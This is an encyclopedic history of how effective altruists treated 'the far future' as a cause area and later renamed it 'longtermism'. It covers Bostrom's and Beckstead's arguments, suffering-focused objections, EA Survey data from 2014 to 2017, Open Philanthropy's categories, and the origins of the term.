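# "Far future" as a cause in effective altruism, and how "longtermism" replaced it

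## The far future as a cause: the argument and the first lists, 2003 to 2013

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who try to find out, with evidence and reasoning, what helps others most, and then to do it. They sort their work into causes, or cause areas, which are broad problems or groups of beneficiaries to which they direct money and careers, such as global poverty or the suffering of farmed animals. In the 2010s they called one of these causes "the far future". The phrase covered both the lives and events of coming centuries, out to billions of years from now, and the work of people who hoped to improve them. Much of that work was on preventing human extinction and on the risks of artificial intelligence. From about 2017, "long-term future" and then "longtermism" took the phrase's place.

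The label often covered two beliefs. The first was that most of the people anyone can help have not been born yet. *The moral value of the far future* (2014), by the charity evaluator GiveWell, described this idea as popular among effective altruists. The second was that an altruist's most important goal should be to prevent human extinction. GiveWell noted that people only sometimes held both. Someone could accept the first and try to help future generations through economic growth, new technology or better values.

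### The argument from the size of the future

The argument has three premises. The first is that joy or pain a hundred years from now matters as much as the same joy or pain ten years from now. The second is that far more people could live in the future than live today. The third is that some things people do now could have a lasting effect on how those future lives go, or on whether anyone lives them at all.

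*The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021), a later presentation of the older argument, uses deliberately low figures. It assumes a 0.1% chance that humanity survives until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, about a billion years from now, and a population of ten billion people in each century. Survival for all ten million centuries would mean 10^17 people, so the expected number of future people is 0.1% of that, which is 10^14, or 100 trillion, more than 10,000 times the number alive now. An expected number weights each outcome by its probability, so a 1% chance of winning £300 has an expected value of £3.

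Influencing the far future is hard because the effects of most actions become impossible to trace within decades. Greaves and colleagues answer with the idea of a persistent state, one the world tends to stay in once it gets there. They compare the world to a golf ball on a windy putting green, which rolls about until it drops into a hole and stays there. Extinction is a persistent state. They borrow an estimate that a $20 billion system for deflecting asteroids would halve the chance of an extinction-level impact this century, from one in a million to one in two million. Multiplied by 100 trillion future people, that reduction saves 50 million lives in expectation, at $400 each. By their figures, the best health charities save about four lives per £10,000. But the comparison depends heavily on the initial guess about humanity's chance of surviving a billion years. If that chance is 0.01%,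 the asteroid system costs $4,000 per life saved, which is no cheaper than the health charities.

### Bostrom on delay and extinction

Eighteen years earlier, Bostrom (2003), a philosopher at Oxford, had estimated in *Astronomical Waste* how many potential lives are lost when humanity delays settling space. Stars are burning energy that an advanced civilization could use to sustain people with good lives. Bostrom assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, holds about 10^13 stars. If future technology could draw 10^42 computer operations per second from each star, and simulating a human mind takes about 10^17, then each century of delay in settling the supercluster forgoes about 10^38 human lives, or 10^29 every second. For readers who doubted that a simulation could be a person, he also gave a lower estimate based on ten billion biological humans around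 each star, which still came to a loss of more than ten trillion potential lives per second.

Bostrom argued that this is a reason to reduce existential risk (the risk of extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential) rather than to speed up technology. Galaxies last for billions of years, while anything people do now could shift the date of settlement by years or decades. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, so cutting existential risk by a single percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. For a standard utilitarian, who wants the largest total of well-being, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

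The conclusion assumes that the value of good lives adds up and that later lives do not count for much less than earlier ones, but it does not require strict utilitarianism. The argument is weaker for someone with a person-affecting view, who wants to make people's lives better but sees no value in creating additional people. Bostrom estimated that, on this view, the main harm of extinction would be the loss of about 40 years of life for each of the six billion people then alive. That is a disaster on the scale of world poverty or disease. He thought the stakes could still be astronomical if those people had even a 1% chance of living long enough to enjoy the settlement of space, but then speed would matter as well as safety.

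According to the reference entry *Astronomical waste*, later writers have mostly used Bostrom's title phrase to mean what extinction would destroy rather than what is lost through delay.

### Beckstead on the trajectory of civilization

*On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (Beckstead, 2013), a philosophy dissertation at Rutgers University, is the book-length defense. Its main thesis is that, from a global perspective, what matters most is to do whatever is best, in expectation, for "the general trajectory along which our descendants develop" over millions to trillions of years. The thesis is about how good outcomes are, and Beckstead left aside what people owe one another. It is also about the priorities of the world as a whole, so it does not imply that everyone should spend their time thinking about the year one million. Beckstead did not have great confidence in the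 thesis and called the arguments for it highly speculative, but aimed to show that it could well be true and that most thoughtful people gave it too little credence.

Population ethics, the study of how good or bad it is to create people, is full of paradoxes, and Beckstead tried to get by without solving them. The method was to cut history into long periods of, say, a thousand years and ask how the value of the whole depends on the value of the parts. Four assumptions do most of the work:

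- Additionality: a period in which people live good lives makes history better than an empty period would.
- Period Independence: how much a period adds does not, by and large, depend on what happens in other periods.
- Temporal Impartiality: nor does it depend on when the period comes.
- Risk Neutrality: an uncertain prospect is worth its expected value.

If we accept all four, the value of a future that stays about equally good grows in proportion to its length. An expected improvement of one millionth in such a future is then enough for the argument.

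Person-affecting views deny Additionality. Beckstead replied to them in *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future*, an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI. He argued that on a strict version of the view, extinction would hardly matter except for its effect on people already alive. He also argued that a moderate version, which gives future people some weight but less weight than people alive today, would favor protecting toddlers alive today from a disease over protecting a greater number of toddlers a few years from now.

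Beckstead had more difficulty with Risk Neutrality. The simplest assumptions that support the thesis also lead to what he called fanaticism, the view that any chance of an infinitely good outcome, however tiny, is better than any chance of a finitely good one. But denying fanaticism conflicts with other principles that seem very obvious. Beckstead had no solution, and advised people to keep using their inconsistent principles "tastefully".

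The dissertation disagrees with Bostrom about what to aim for. Curing a child's blindness has proximate benefits, which are the benefits people usually think of. It also has ripple effects, as the child grows up to earn more, the parents have more time, and others gain in turn. Often these effects only speed up development, moving the world a little faster along the path it was already on. A trajectory change alters the path itself. Preventing extinction would be an extreme example. Smaller ones include the rise of Christianity and the drafting of the US Constitution, which could easily have gone differently and were hard for later generations to undo.

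Reducing existential risk is therefore one way to shape the far future, and perhaps not the best. Teaching the next generation better values might also slightly improve everything that follows. Bostrom replied to Beckstead by e-mail that a civilization stuck forever in a very bad state already counts as an existential catastrophe, and suggested that many sufficiently good civilizations might eventually approach the best outcome anyway. If they do, there is little to worry about beyond existential risk. Beckstead's wider target is better if civilizations can instead settle into many states of middling quality, but neither man had a way to find out whether they can.

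In practice, people could choose between targeted efforts, such as deflecting an asteroid, and broad ones, such as improving education, science or government, whose benefits nobody can foresee in detail. Beckstead did not know where on that spectrum the best opportunities lay, but the thesis had already changed some of his rankings. He believed that preventing suffering on factory farms has very few ripple effects, so he now ranked it much lower relative to other things. He also found it more plausible that saving a life in a rich country is worth substantially more than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because rich countries innovate more. These judgments meant that the far future competed directly with the movement's work on animals and global poverty.

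### The first lists

After an Effective Altruism Summit in the summer of 2013, Luke Muehlhauser, who also conducted the MIRI interview, wrote a newcomers' guide to the movement under the screen name lukeprog. The guide, *Four focus areas of effective altruism* (lukeprog, 2013), listed the movement's activities in order of how large and visible they seemed: poverty reduction, "meta" work (building the movement and helping its members choose priorities), the far future, and animal suffering.

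For the far future, Muehlhauser cited Bostrom and Beckstead and listed two organizations. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which Beckstead had just joined, was the movement's main center for research on existential risk. MIRI was doing the research it thought necessary for humanity to build "Friendly AI" one day. Muehlhauser added that some effective altruists, Holden Karnofsky among them, thought nearer-term goals might serve the far future better.

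The list described the people already in the movement. Muehlhauser called it only one possible categorization, and left out environmental work because he knew of few effective altruists who had chosen it after looking closely at the other areas. Even so, the list caught on. *Effective altruism as global catastrophe mitigation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says effective altruists joke that the four areas come from this one blog post. In a 2022 comment on the guide, Max Dalton said he was somewhat hesitant about how canonical it had become, and another reader remembered people speaking of "the four cause areas of EA" as if there were no others. The LessWrong post treats the causes as groups of beings whom others commonly overlook (the global poor, animals, and people who do not yet exist), which helps explain how the far future, a period of time, could be listed beside poverty and animals.

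That August, 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, published *How important are future generations?* (Todd, 2013), which presented Beckstead's research as a reason to judge causes mainly by their effect on the long-term direction of civilization. Its October article, *Influencing the Far Future*, discussed what anyone could do about that direction. It argued that the effects of most changes disappear over millions of years, and that a change made today can last only where more than one stable outcome is possible. It gave extinction and the values of a long-lived civilization as the clearest cases. Speeding up progress would also have a lasting effect, since every later event would happen a little earlier, but the article reported a consensus that this hardly changes the future's value. It also included a category for effects that nobody had thought of yet.

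The most popular approaches were building the movement, managing the impacts of AI, researching far-future effects, and improving how people and institutions make decisions. 80,000 Hours described three kinds of AI work: studying what human-level AI might do to society, designing safety mechanisms for scenarios people could already imagine, and advancing the understanding of intelligence ahead of the practical ability to build it. It acknowledged that most AI researchers were moderately or highly skeptical, chiefly because they thought human-level AI was quite distant. It listed climate change and nuclear disarmament under mainstream altruism, and expected a relatively modest long-term benefit from that work because even very pessimistic scenarios seemed unlikely to end life on Earth. 80,000 Hours compiled the list from its knowledge of a small community around a few organizations and did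 not mean it as an endorsement. The list is good evidence of what "far future" meant in 2013 but weak evidence of what would help.

### Happiness, suffering and the same label

People who agreed that the far future matters most disagreed about what to hope for. Bostrom and Beckstead wanted humanity to survive and flourish. Brian Tomasik, an essayist whose main concern was suffering, was alarmed by the same astronomical numbers. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) estimated a roughly 70% chance that settling space would cause more suffering than it prevented. (He revised the essay until 2019, but was already using that figure in 2013.) Settlers might spread wild animals to other planets, run vast simulations of evolution or war full of minds that feel pain, or build AI out of subroutines that suffer. Tomasik advised people to work on making such a future more humane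 if it happens, rather than on ensuring that it happens. He also advised against fighting supporters of space settlement, who would probably win, and proposed a bargain in which they could expand in exchange for stronger safeguards against suffering.

The disagreement appeared in the comments on the LessWrong copy of Muehlhauser's guide. Muehlhauser had written that many effective altruists value future people about as much as present ones, and "therefore" find nearly all potential value in the far future. Adriano Mannino, who specialized in ethics, objected that a person can care about everyone equally, whenever they live, without wanting to fill the universe with happy people. He argued that Bostrom's conclusion also requires the belief that creating happy people is morally urgent, and Muehlhauser deleted the "therefore".

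Beckstead replied that people who care mainly about suffering could still accept his thesis, since nearly all possible suffering lies in the far future too. He had assumed in the dissertation, without arguing for it, that a future in which humans have great influence would be good. Someone who rejected that assumption could agree that the long-run future matters most but work on different aspects of it. Mannino agreed fully and called the general conclusion "very obvious".

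The remaining question was how much happiness it takes to make up for a miserable life, which Tomasik had discussed in *Omelas and Space Colonization* (2013). Another commenter observed that, by Tomasik's estimate, expected future happiness would exceed expected suffering by a factor of between 2 and 50 under most people's trade-off between pleasure and pain. Tomasik thought the range was reasonable but called the trade-off "insane", because it meant something like accepting a minute of medieval torture for a few days or weeks of good life. Under his own trade-off, the future was almost certain to be bad in expectation.

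The disagreement affected what people should fund. Preventing an engineered pandemic makes a populated future more likely, which is what Tomasik feared. In a later essay on the website Reducing Suffering, he argued that AI was different. A rogue AI would probably settle space too, so stopping one would not determine whether space is settled, and he thought it reasonably likely that work on AI risk would reduce suffering on balance. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) took up the same worry and named both human settlers and misaligned AI as possible causes of such suffering.

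## How surveys and a large funder used the category, 2014 to 2017

The EA Survey, which a small team first ran in May 2014 and repeated in 2015 and 2017, asked effective altruists which causes they supported. It is the main record of how many people in the movement cared about the far future in those years. The number depends heavily on how the team divided causes into options, and the team changed those options after the first survey.

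### The 2014 options

In *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, Hurford, Reese and colleagues reported answers from 813 self-described effective altruists. Respondents could select any number of ten causes. Poverty had the most supporters, with 579. Three options dealt with the future: "Existential risk (artificial intelligence)" had 332 supporters, "Existential risk (other)" had 301, and "Far future concerns (besides existential risk)" had the fewest of any cause, with 233.

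The far-future option was for people who mainly wanted to improve the long run by some means other than preventing human extinction, such as spreading better values or, like Tomasik, making a populated future less cruel.

The analysts also used the phrase much more broadly. They had expected roughly equal support for each of Muehlhauser's four focus areas, so they regrouped their ten causes to match. They combined AI, other existential risks and the far future into one cluster, and found that 441 people (54% of the sample) had ticked at least one of the three. The cluster came third, behind meta work with 616 and poverty with 579, and well ahead of animals with 296. The three options received 866 ticks in total, so the cluster's supporters ticked about two each on average. Support for the "far future" was therefore 29% of the sample in the narrower sense and 54% in the broader one.

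Ticking a cause was also a weak commitment, because respondents were choosing causes they thought they should devote resources to, and could choose one without giving up another. Donations are stronger evidence of commitment. In 2013, 77 of the respondents gave money to MIRI, while 211 gave to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets.

Nobody has a list of all effective altruists, so the team posted links wherever they expected to find some. LessWrong supplied 288 of the 813 respondents, more than any other source the team could trace. GiveWell, whose top charities all worked on global poverty, did not distribute the survey. The sample therefore probably overstates support for work on existential risk, but it is hard to say by how much. Among respondents from LessWrong, 45.5% supported that work, compared with 40.0% of those from the main EA Facebook group and 33.9% of those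 the team contacted personally. Hurford and colleagues treat this gap as statistically significant in their main text and one of their tables, but say in their appendix that cause choice did not differ significantly between the groups. Either way, a third of the least enthusiastic group supported the work, so LessWrong readers cannot account for most of the support.

### The 2015 and 2017 surveys

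In 2015 the team replaced the tick boxes with a five-point rating for each cause, from deserving no resources to being the top priority. They also reduced the three future-related options to two, AI and "non-AI far future". In their 2017 results they once called the second option "non-AI far future existential risk". The far-future option had excluded existential risk in 2014, but by 2017 it was where respondents could register concern about any existential risk except AI.

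*The 2015 Survey of Effective Altruists* (Cundy, 2016) covered 2,352 self-described effective altruists, nearly three times as many as the year before. Poverty was the top priority for 37% of them. According to .impact, the group that ran the survey, cause prioritization (research into which causes matter most) came second with 9.4%, so AI and the non-AI far future must each have had a smaller share.

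By 2017 both options had grown. AI was the top priority for 237 respondents (about 16%) and the non-AI far future for 150 (about 10%). Their combined total of 387, or roughly 26%, puts the far future second, ahead of cause prioritization (19%) but more than 200 behind poverty, which was the top priority for 601 (nearly 41%). The combined total may be a little too high, because respondents rated each cause separately and anyone who gave both options the top rating is counted twice.

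The survey team at first accidentally published a graph of "near-top" priorities under the heading of top priorities. A reader added the two future-related bars, got about 800 people against 600 for poverty, and concluded that most effective altruists put the long-run future first. The corrected graph showed that they did not. But the reader had a good reason to add the bars. "Poverty" already combined health, education and economic programs, so it was at least as reasonable to combine AI with the rest of the far future.

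LessWrong's influence on the sample had meanwhile shrunk. The share of respondents who first heard of effective altruism there fell from 31% in 2014 to 20% in 2015. For 2017, McGeoch and Hurford traced only 19 of 856 respondents, or 2.2%, to a LessWrong link. More LessWrong readers in the sample therefore does not explain the growth in support for AI. Other changes in who answered could still explain part of it, since McGeoch and Hurford found that people from different sources favored different causes.

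Hurford and Barnett got around this problem by matching the responses of 184 people who had taken both the 2015 and 2017 surveys. For each cause, they counted the people who had started rating it a top or near-top priority and subtracted those who had stopped. AI gained a net 29 people, with 36 moving toward it and 7 away. The non-AI far future gained 14, while poverty lost 8 and politics lost 13. The poverty figure understates how many people rated it slightly lower in 2017, because 19% of the group had stopped calling it the top priority, but most of them still rated it near the top.

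These are real changes of mind, but in a small and unusual group. The 184 exclude anyone who left the movement between the two surveys, perhaps because they disliked its growing interest in AI. Hurford and Barnett also found that veterans, who had learned about effective altruism by 2013, were keener on AI and less keen on poverty than newcomers were. This is consistent with people joining because of poverty and moving toward AI as they learn more. But in the 2015 survey the veterans had been keener on poverty than the newcomers were, so some of the difference may come from who joined and when.

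Among respondents who donated, 10.9% of men gave to far-future organizations, compared with 1.6% of women. For poverty the figures were 50.6% and 46%, a difference that could be due to chance. The donation question listed only two far-future organizations, and MIRI was the more popular. The gender gap in far-future giving therefore largely reflects who gave to MIRI, an AI safety group with close ties to LessWrong. LessWrong's recruits in the 2014 survey were 84.5% male. Listing MIRI there also meant that the 2017 survey team counted AI as part of the far future when analyzing donations, although they treated it as a separate cause when analyzing priorities.

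### Was it a cause at all?

Five days after the 2014 survey results appeared, Gaensbauer (2015), in *What Cause(s) Do You Support?*, complained that some of the options were hardly causes. Gaensbauer called "cause prioritization" and the "far future" vague and "arguably spurious" because they could overlap with virtually any other cause. Gaensbauer reasoned that effective altruists could work on something specific and still think the far future was possibly the most important thing, since anyone would want to preserve what they value indefinitely.

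The objection applies especially to Beckstead's version of the idea, which could count anyone who improves schools or government as working on the far future. It applies less to the AI option, because "reduce the risk from advanced AI" describes a problem someone can work on. The analysts combined the two, which made the cluster easier to compare with poverty but left it without a clear boundary.

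A commenter on the 2017 results said the options mixed ends and means. Some, such as poverty, animals and the far future, were about whom or what to help, while others, such as politics and rationality, were about how to do it. The commenter wanted separate questions about each, plus one about population ethics. The commenter suspected that some people cared about the total happiness in the history of the universe but still supported near-term causes, because they doubted that existential risks were likely or that they could do anything about them. The survey could not distinguish those people from people who gave future generations little weight.

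### Karnofsky's two questions

In his July 2014 post on GiveWell's blog about the moral value of the far future, GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky separated how much the far future matters from what to do about it. He spoke for himself but expected most of the staff to agree with most of the post. He broadly accepted that most of the good people do may come from their effects on future generations. Life had improved enormously over several centuries, he reasoned, and people who contributed to that, even in small ways, may have done far more for later generations than for their own. This belief drew him to scientific research and to global catastrophic risks, meaning risks of very great worldwide harm, permanent or not. He said that without it he would probably have favored aid to the poor in developing countries, and would have been far more interested in animal welfare.

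He gave only limited weight to Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste". He could find no obvious flaw in its reasoning, but it depended on specific, largely speculative predictions about the distant future, and he thought it irrational to let such an argument dominate his decisions. He was also unsure what would change if he accepted it completely, since someone who thinks future generations matter a great deal might act much like someone who thinks they matter overwhelmingly.

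People often asked Karnofsky how he could care about the far future and still give to GiveWell's top charities. He answered that when we are very uncertain and see few good chances to make an enormous difference, it is reasonable to make a smaller difference we can be confident in. He thought this approach had the better track record, even judged only by its long-run effects. The steam engine, for instance, came from people pursuing tangible benefits, and he knew of few great successes from speculating about the distant future, though that may be partly because few people had tried. Tangible projects also give quick feedback, so the people running them learn more, and a richer, more capable world should be better at handling catastrophes.

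Karnofsky also objected to the step from "the far future matters most" to "work on preventing catastrophes". Bostrom's broad definition of existential risk would seem to include permanent economic stagnation. On that definition, almost anything that makes people more capable reduces existential risk, so Bostrom's advice no longer singles out asteroids, pandemics or AI. Karnofsky still considered catastrophic risks a promising area for philanthropy, and he encouraged people to attempt long shots if they were well placed to do so, but he did not think anyone knew enough to declare it the most important cause.

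Three of the comments challenged him from different directions:

- Jacy Anthis, a co-author of the 2014 survey report, thought Karnofsky was too quick to treat animal welfare as a short-term cause. Vast numbers of animals and other sentient beings might exist in the far future, and changing people's attitudes now could affect how they are treated. Anthis also thought that changing attitudes was unlikely to do harm, while economic growth easily might. Karnofsky replied that empowering people can lead to good effects by more routes than changing attitudes toward animals can.
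- The economist Robin Hanson pointed out that Karnofsky had ignored a very robust way to help the future, which is to save money and let later people spend it. Karnofsky doubted that he could write conditions today that would still ensure good spending in a hundred years. He granted that $1,000 at 2% real interest becomes about $1 million in 350 years, but argued that helping people compounds too, since a bed net is an investment in somebody's future.
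- Tomasik agreed that "minimize existential risk" is almost empty advice if existential risk just means a bad future. If it meant extinction, Tomasik would reject the advice, because there was more scope for changing how the future goes than for changing whether humans survive. Tomasik also sided with Bostrom against valuing speed for its own sake. That was a problem for anyone who hoped to help the far future through faster growth, since they would have to show that growth makes it better as well as earlier.

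Karnofsky agreed with Tomasik, though he did not think Bostrom had conclusively proved the point about speed. Of the three comments, Tomasik's is the most damaging, because much of Karnofsky's case for tangible good depends on general progress improving the far future.

The same weakness had come up in a private e-mail exchange earlier in 2014. Beckstead (2014) published highlights that August in *Conversation with Holden Karnofsky, Nick Beckstead, and Eliezer Yudkowsky*. Beckstead had suggested that making the future even 1% worse forever could outweigh short-term considerations. Karnofsky thought this pointed toward broad improvements, such as the work of the Against Malaria Foundation. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, asked how bed nets would lead to a 1% better long-term future. Karnofsky guessed that a 1% better Earth might handle a major technological transition 1% better, but admitted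 that he had not thought about it much.

Karnofsky argued more convincingly that astronomical numbers make little practical difference. He told Beckstead that the importance of the far future was a reasonably mainstream view, since many people fund science for that reason. He thought most catastrophic risks were neglected because the people who would benefit from reducing them are so widely scattered, not because the public was indifferent to the future. He also thought that valuing the prevention of extinction at about five times the world's current population would lead to most of the same conclusions as Bostrom's much larger figure.

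Beckstead offered refuges, shelters meant to help humanity survive a disaster, as a counterexample. He thought they would be "obviously dumb" if preventing extinction were worth five times the population, but interesting at Bostrom's scale. He then worked through an example with ten billion people, a 1% risk of doom, and a $1 billion refuge that removes a thousandth of that risk. Preventing extinction is worth 50 billion lives on Karnofsky's figure, so the refuge would save the equivalent of 500,000 lives at $2,000 each. Beckstead publicly withdrew the counterexample, although he doubted that real refuges would work so well.

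### What the funder called it

Karnofsky's view mattered because he was helping to choose causes for GiveWell Labs, which looked for opportunities beyond GiveWell's usual charities. It was considering committing $5 million to $30 million a year to each cause it chose. GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project in August 2014, then Open Philanthropy, and is now Coefficient Giving.

Open Philanthropy did not use "far future" as a program name. Karnofsky (2015), in *Progress in 2014 and Plans for 2015*, divided its work into U.S. policy, global catastrophic risks, scientific research, and global health and development. Open Philanthropy still used the first three names when it reviewed its progress the following year.

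The future was a reason for choosing one of these categories, global catastrophic risks. In *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*, a GiveWell post from June 2014, Berger defined these as risks bad enough to worsen humanity's "very long-term trajectory", from a dramatic slowdown in rising living standards to extinction. Berger estimated that natural risks such as asteroids might kill only hundreds or thousands of people a year on average. The case for working on catastrophic risks therefore depended on new technologies, which could be much more dangerous, and on how much weight one gives to future generations. Future generations also cannot hold today's governments to account, which helped explain why these risks were neglected.

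Berger's leading candidates were biosecurity, research on geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate), and AI, in that order. He was least sure about AI because most researchers in the field seemed unconcerned about the rapid development of powerful autonomous systems. Karnofsky added a note saying he found AI considerably more promising, because the stakes justified some work even if it had a low chance of making a difference. By March 2016, Open Philanthropy's *Global catastrophic risks* listed biosecurity and advanced AI as the focus areas. Geoengineering was not included.

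As late as 2025 the funder's website listed no far-future program. It carried a copy of Karnofsky's GiveWell post under "Global Catastrophic Risks", though Karnofsky spends much of the post arguing that people who value the far future need not make those risks their priority.

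## How "longtermism" took over, 2017 to 2019

Effective altruists replaced "far future" in two steps. Around 2017 many of them began to say "long-term future", a new name for the same cause. Over the next two years they took up "longtermism", which names a belief about what matters. Todd had already written about the "long-term direction of civilization" in August 2013, a month after Muehlhauser listed "the far future" as a focus area, and people used both kinds of phrase for years.

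### The long run as common sense

*Why long-run focused effective altruism is more common sense* (Todd, 2014) proposed a new way to pitch the cause before anyone campaigned to change its name. Todd argued that someone who sets out to do the most for people alive today ends up giving cash to poor Kenyan farmers, which struck many people as naive and narrow because science, technology and better government had driven so much of past progress. Someone who also cares about future people will want new technology, economic growth, better global institutions, smarter leaders and more social science, which Todd thought was much closer to what most people mean by improving the world.

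Todd thought the long-run approach became strange only when people took it to an extreme and also believed that reducing existential risk is the best way to help the future and that AI is the most pressing such risk. Because people associated the approach with this version, effective altruists often played down the long run with newcomers and talked about malaria nets. Todd suggested introducing people to a moderate long-run view first.

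Several commenters were unconvinced. One asked which research fund to donate to, and who knows how to make economies grow. Another asked what a long-run donor would do with a thousand dollars instead of buying bed nets, and had heard no impressive answer from "quite a few far-future focused people". Carl Shulman, who was working with Beckstead on related questions, doubted that the principle itself was common sense. He said that many people think it is common sense to look after their own community, and that they like nuclear disarmament or scientific research because they can see the benefit at home. In his view, if long-run reasoning leads to the same conclusions, that is something of a coincidence, and it may lead to outlandish ones too.

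Todd replied that the two kinds of effective altruist differ in how they evaluate impact, whatever projects they choose. A moderate long-run altruist could even decide that malaria nets were the best thing to fund, though with less certainty. Surveys at the time listed "far future" as one cause among several, but Todd was describing a standard for judging all causes, which is much closer to what "longtermism" came to mean.

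### Dropping "far"

The clearest early objection to the old phrase came from Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher and co-founder of the movement, who was writing a book about preserving humanity's future. Wiblin (2017) interviewed him for *Toby Ord on why the long-term future of humanity matters*, a podcast that 80,000 Hours published on September 6, 2017. Ord said that some effective altruists had "played around with" terms like "far future" and "distant future". He thought these terms rightly conveyed that the argument gets its force from a period much longer than the next 100 or 200 years. But they also suggested a preoccupation with what some possibly small group of people does a million years from now, and no interest in anyone who lives before then, whereas Ord wanted to count every generation equally.

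This correction to the principle is fair, but it makes little difference to the priorities. If every generation counts equally and millions more may follow, distant generations still get nearly all the weight.

The 2017 EA Survey had an option for the "non-AI far future". A reader of the results also complained that "far future" made the perspective sound weirder than it was, and asked the survey team to switch the following year to "long-term future", which the reader said was "quickly becoming the preferred terminology". The team added the request to its list of things to consider for 2018.

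Other readers disliked the replacement, "long-term future". One assumed that it really meant existential risks and thought it would be clearer and more honest to say so, since factory farm reform, policy change and environmental protection also affect the long term. Someone replied that "existential risk" might make newcomers think of existentialism, and that even people who know the term often use it to mean only extinction. A third reader preferred an unfamiliar technical term because people would look it up, whereas they would assume they already understood "long-term future". This reader also objected that the new phrase made existential risks sound distant, though some people working on them had nearer dates in mind than some campaigners against factory farming. The reader suggested "global catastrophic risk" or "technological risk" instead. The first reader liked both, and called "long-term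 future" a "pretty obvious branding tactic" by people who prioritize catastrophic risks.

The accusation is partly fair as a description of the survey, since the survey team had once labeled the non-AI option as existential risk. But "existential risk" would have been a poor name for the wider idea, which also included Beckstead's smaller trajectory changes and Tomasik's hope of a less cruel future.

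### Who said "longtermism" first

In the same podcast, Ord described his position as "what I call longtermism", the view that people matter just as much no matter when they exist. Wiblin asked whether that was now the name of the school of thought. Ord replied, "That's the word I'm using," and agreed that the best term was still an open question. Wiblin had also heard "preservationism", and thought "conservationism" might have worked if environmentalists had not already taken it. In the show notes, 80,000 Hours spelled the word "long-termism" and listed this part of the conversation as "What is this school of thought called?"

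William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher and a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, gave his own account on the EA Forum in July 2019. He wrote that Ord and Joe Carlsmith had started leading discussions about better terms, which Ord's book had made more urgent, and that he himself proposed "longtermism" in October 2017. The podcast in which Ord used the word had come out at least three weeks earlier. MacAskill may have been defining a word his colleagues already used, or he may have misremembered the month. Ord's use is the earlier one on record, but it does not prove that he invented the word. As one of MacAskill's readers pointed out, business writers already used "long-termism" to mean investing and running companies for long-term returns.

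MacAskill did not present the word as a replacement for "far future". He said that the most common way to refer to this cluster of views had been to talk about "people interested in x-risk reduction", and he found five faults with that:

- It is cumbersome and somewhat jargony.
- It is a double negative, since reducing a risk means preventing something bad, when the real aim is a good future.
- People tend to hear "existential risk" as extinction alone.
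- Someone might want to reduce existential risk purely for the sake of people alive today, if the danger this century is high and there is a lot we can do about it.
- Someone might care about the long run and work on something else, such as improving values or political institutions before they become fixed. The economist Tyler Cowen, for example, favors faster economic and technological progress.

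"Longtermism" had at least two predecessors. "Far future" was the heading in lists and surveys, while "x-risk" described what many of the people under that heading worked on. Todd had also tried to name the cluster of views, although MacAskill wrote that it had lacked a name until recently. Madan's *The value of the distant future*, a repost of an article by Todd, uses "long-term value thesis" for the claim that anyone who wants to help people in general should be concerned mainly with how the long term goes. The article refers readers to the Ord podcast, so Todd's term was still in use after Ord had offered his.

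### Three strengths of the view

In 2017 MacAskill proposed defining longtermism as the view that the value of what we do today depends, more than on anything else, on its effects in the very long run. By 2019 he thought the word covered several views that needed separate names. Plain longtermism would mean being particularly concerned with ensuring that long-run outcomes go well. Strong longtermism would mean that those outcomes are what we should be most concerned about, as in his original definition. Very strong longtermism would mean that they are overwhelmingly important. He thought the main thesis of Beckstead's dissertation was close to the strong version, while its title suggested the very strong one.

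MacAskill used "longtermism" without a qualifier for the weakest view mainly because he expected that view to win more support. He guessed that most people would find it attractive, including policymakers and business leaders, whereas even proponents of strong longtermism found the strong version unintuitive. If the public came to treat the long-run future as one important priority and acted on that, he thought, the movement would achieve most of what it wanted. He also pointed to environmentalists, who say that protecting the environment is important, and feminists, who say the same of women's rights, without claiming that nothing matters more. The ideologies he could think of that put one thing above everything else were totalitarian Marxism and fascism, which he did not want to emulate. A commenter offered Christianity and utilitarianism as counterexamples.

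These reasons for choosing a label don't show which of the three views is true. Another commenter warned that people would probably use "longtermist" and "far futurist" interchangeably, whatever the official definition was. Someone who doubted that a particular far-future project was the best use of money might then be told that future people matter equally, which the doubter had never denied.

MacAskill's proposed definition of the weak view had three parts: people who live in the future matter as much morally as people alive today; society currently privileges the present; and we should act to correct that and help the long-run future go well. Several readers thought the first part was too strong. MacAskill kept it to exclude a view common among economists, who discount future well-being by about 1.5% a year simply because it comes later. On that view, people a billion years from now matter,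 but so little that effects beyond a few centuries make no practical difference.

The second part implies that longtermism would stop being true if society ever came to care enough about the future. MacAskill welcomed this, because nobody would need the idea any longer. A commenter objected that this would make it very hard to describe a society where everyone was a longtermist.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves had suggested a simpler definition, that an outcome has the same intrinsic value whenever it occurs. This is nearly what Ord had meant by the word in the podcast. MacAskill thought it too broad, because someone could accept it and still believe that nobody can usefully influence the long run. He wanted a word that would lead more people to act. One reader accepted the claim about value, and said that doubt about whether anyone can affect the long run was their only reason for not identifying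 as a longtermist. Another had been using "temporal cosmopolitanism" for the claim about value alone.

In November 2021 MacAskill settled on a shorter definition of longtermism: "positively influencing the longterm future is a key moral priority of our time". For strong longtermism, he changed "a" to "the". The wording no longer included the claim that people matter equally whenever they live, which had been Ord's entire definition.

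### How the words spread

Open Philanthropy was using "long-termist" by January 2018, a year and a half before MacAskill tried to standardize the noun. It was deciding how to divide its money among "worldviews", meaning sets of highly debatable beliefs that favor a certain kind of giving. Someone with a long-termist worldview puts very high value on the long-term future and judges a grant by how much it improves the odds of a good long-term outcome for civilization. Open Philanthropy contrasted this with two "near-termist" worldviews, one in which only humans count and one in which animals also have significant weight.

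Open Philanthropy planned to divide its capital into "buckets", each with its own standard for grants, because measuring every grant on a single scale, such as people helped per dollar, would probably have sent nearly all the money to one worldview. It expected to recommend at least 50% for the long-termist buckets combined and about 10% for "straightforward charity", which in the near future would mean GiveWell's recommendations. These figures were tentative, and the funders behind Good Ventures, the foundation Open Philanthropy advised, had the final say.

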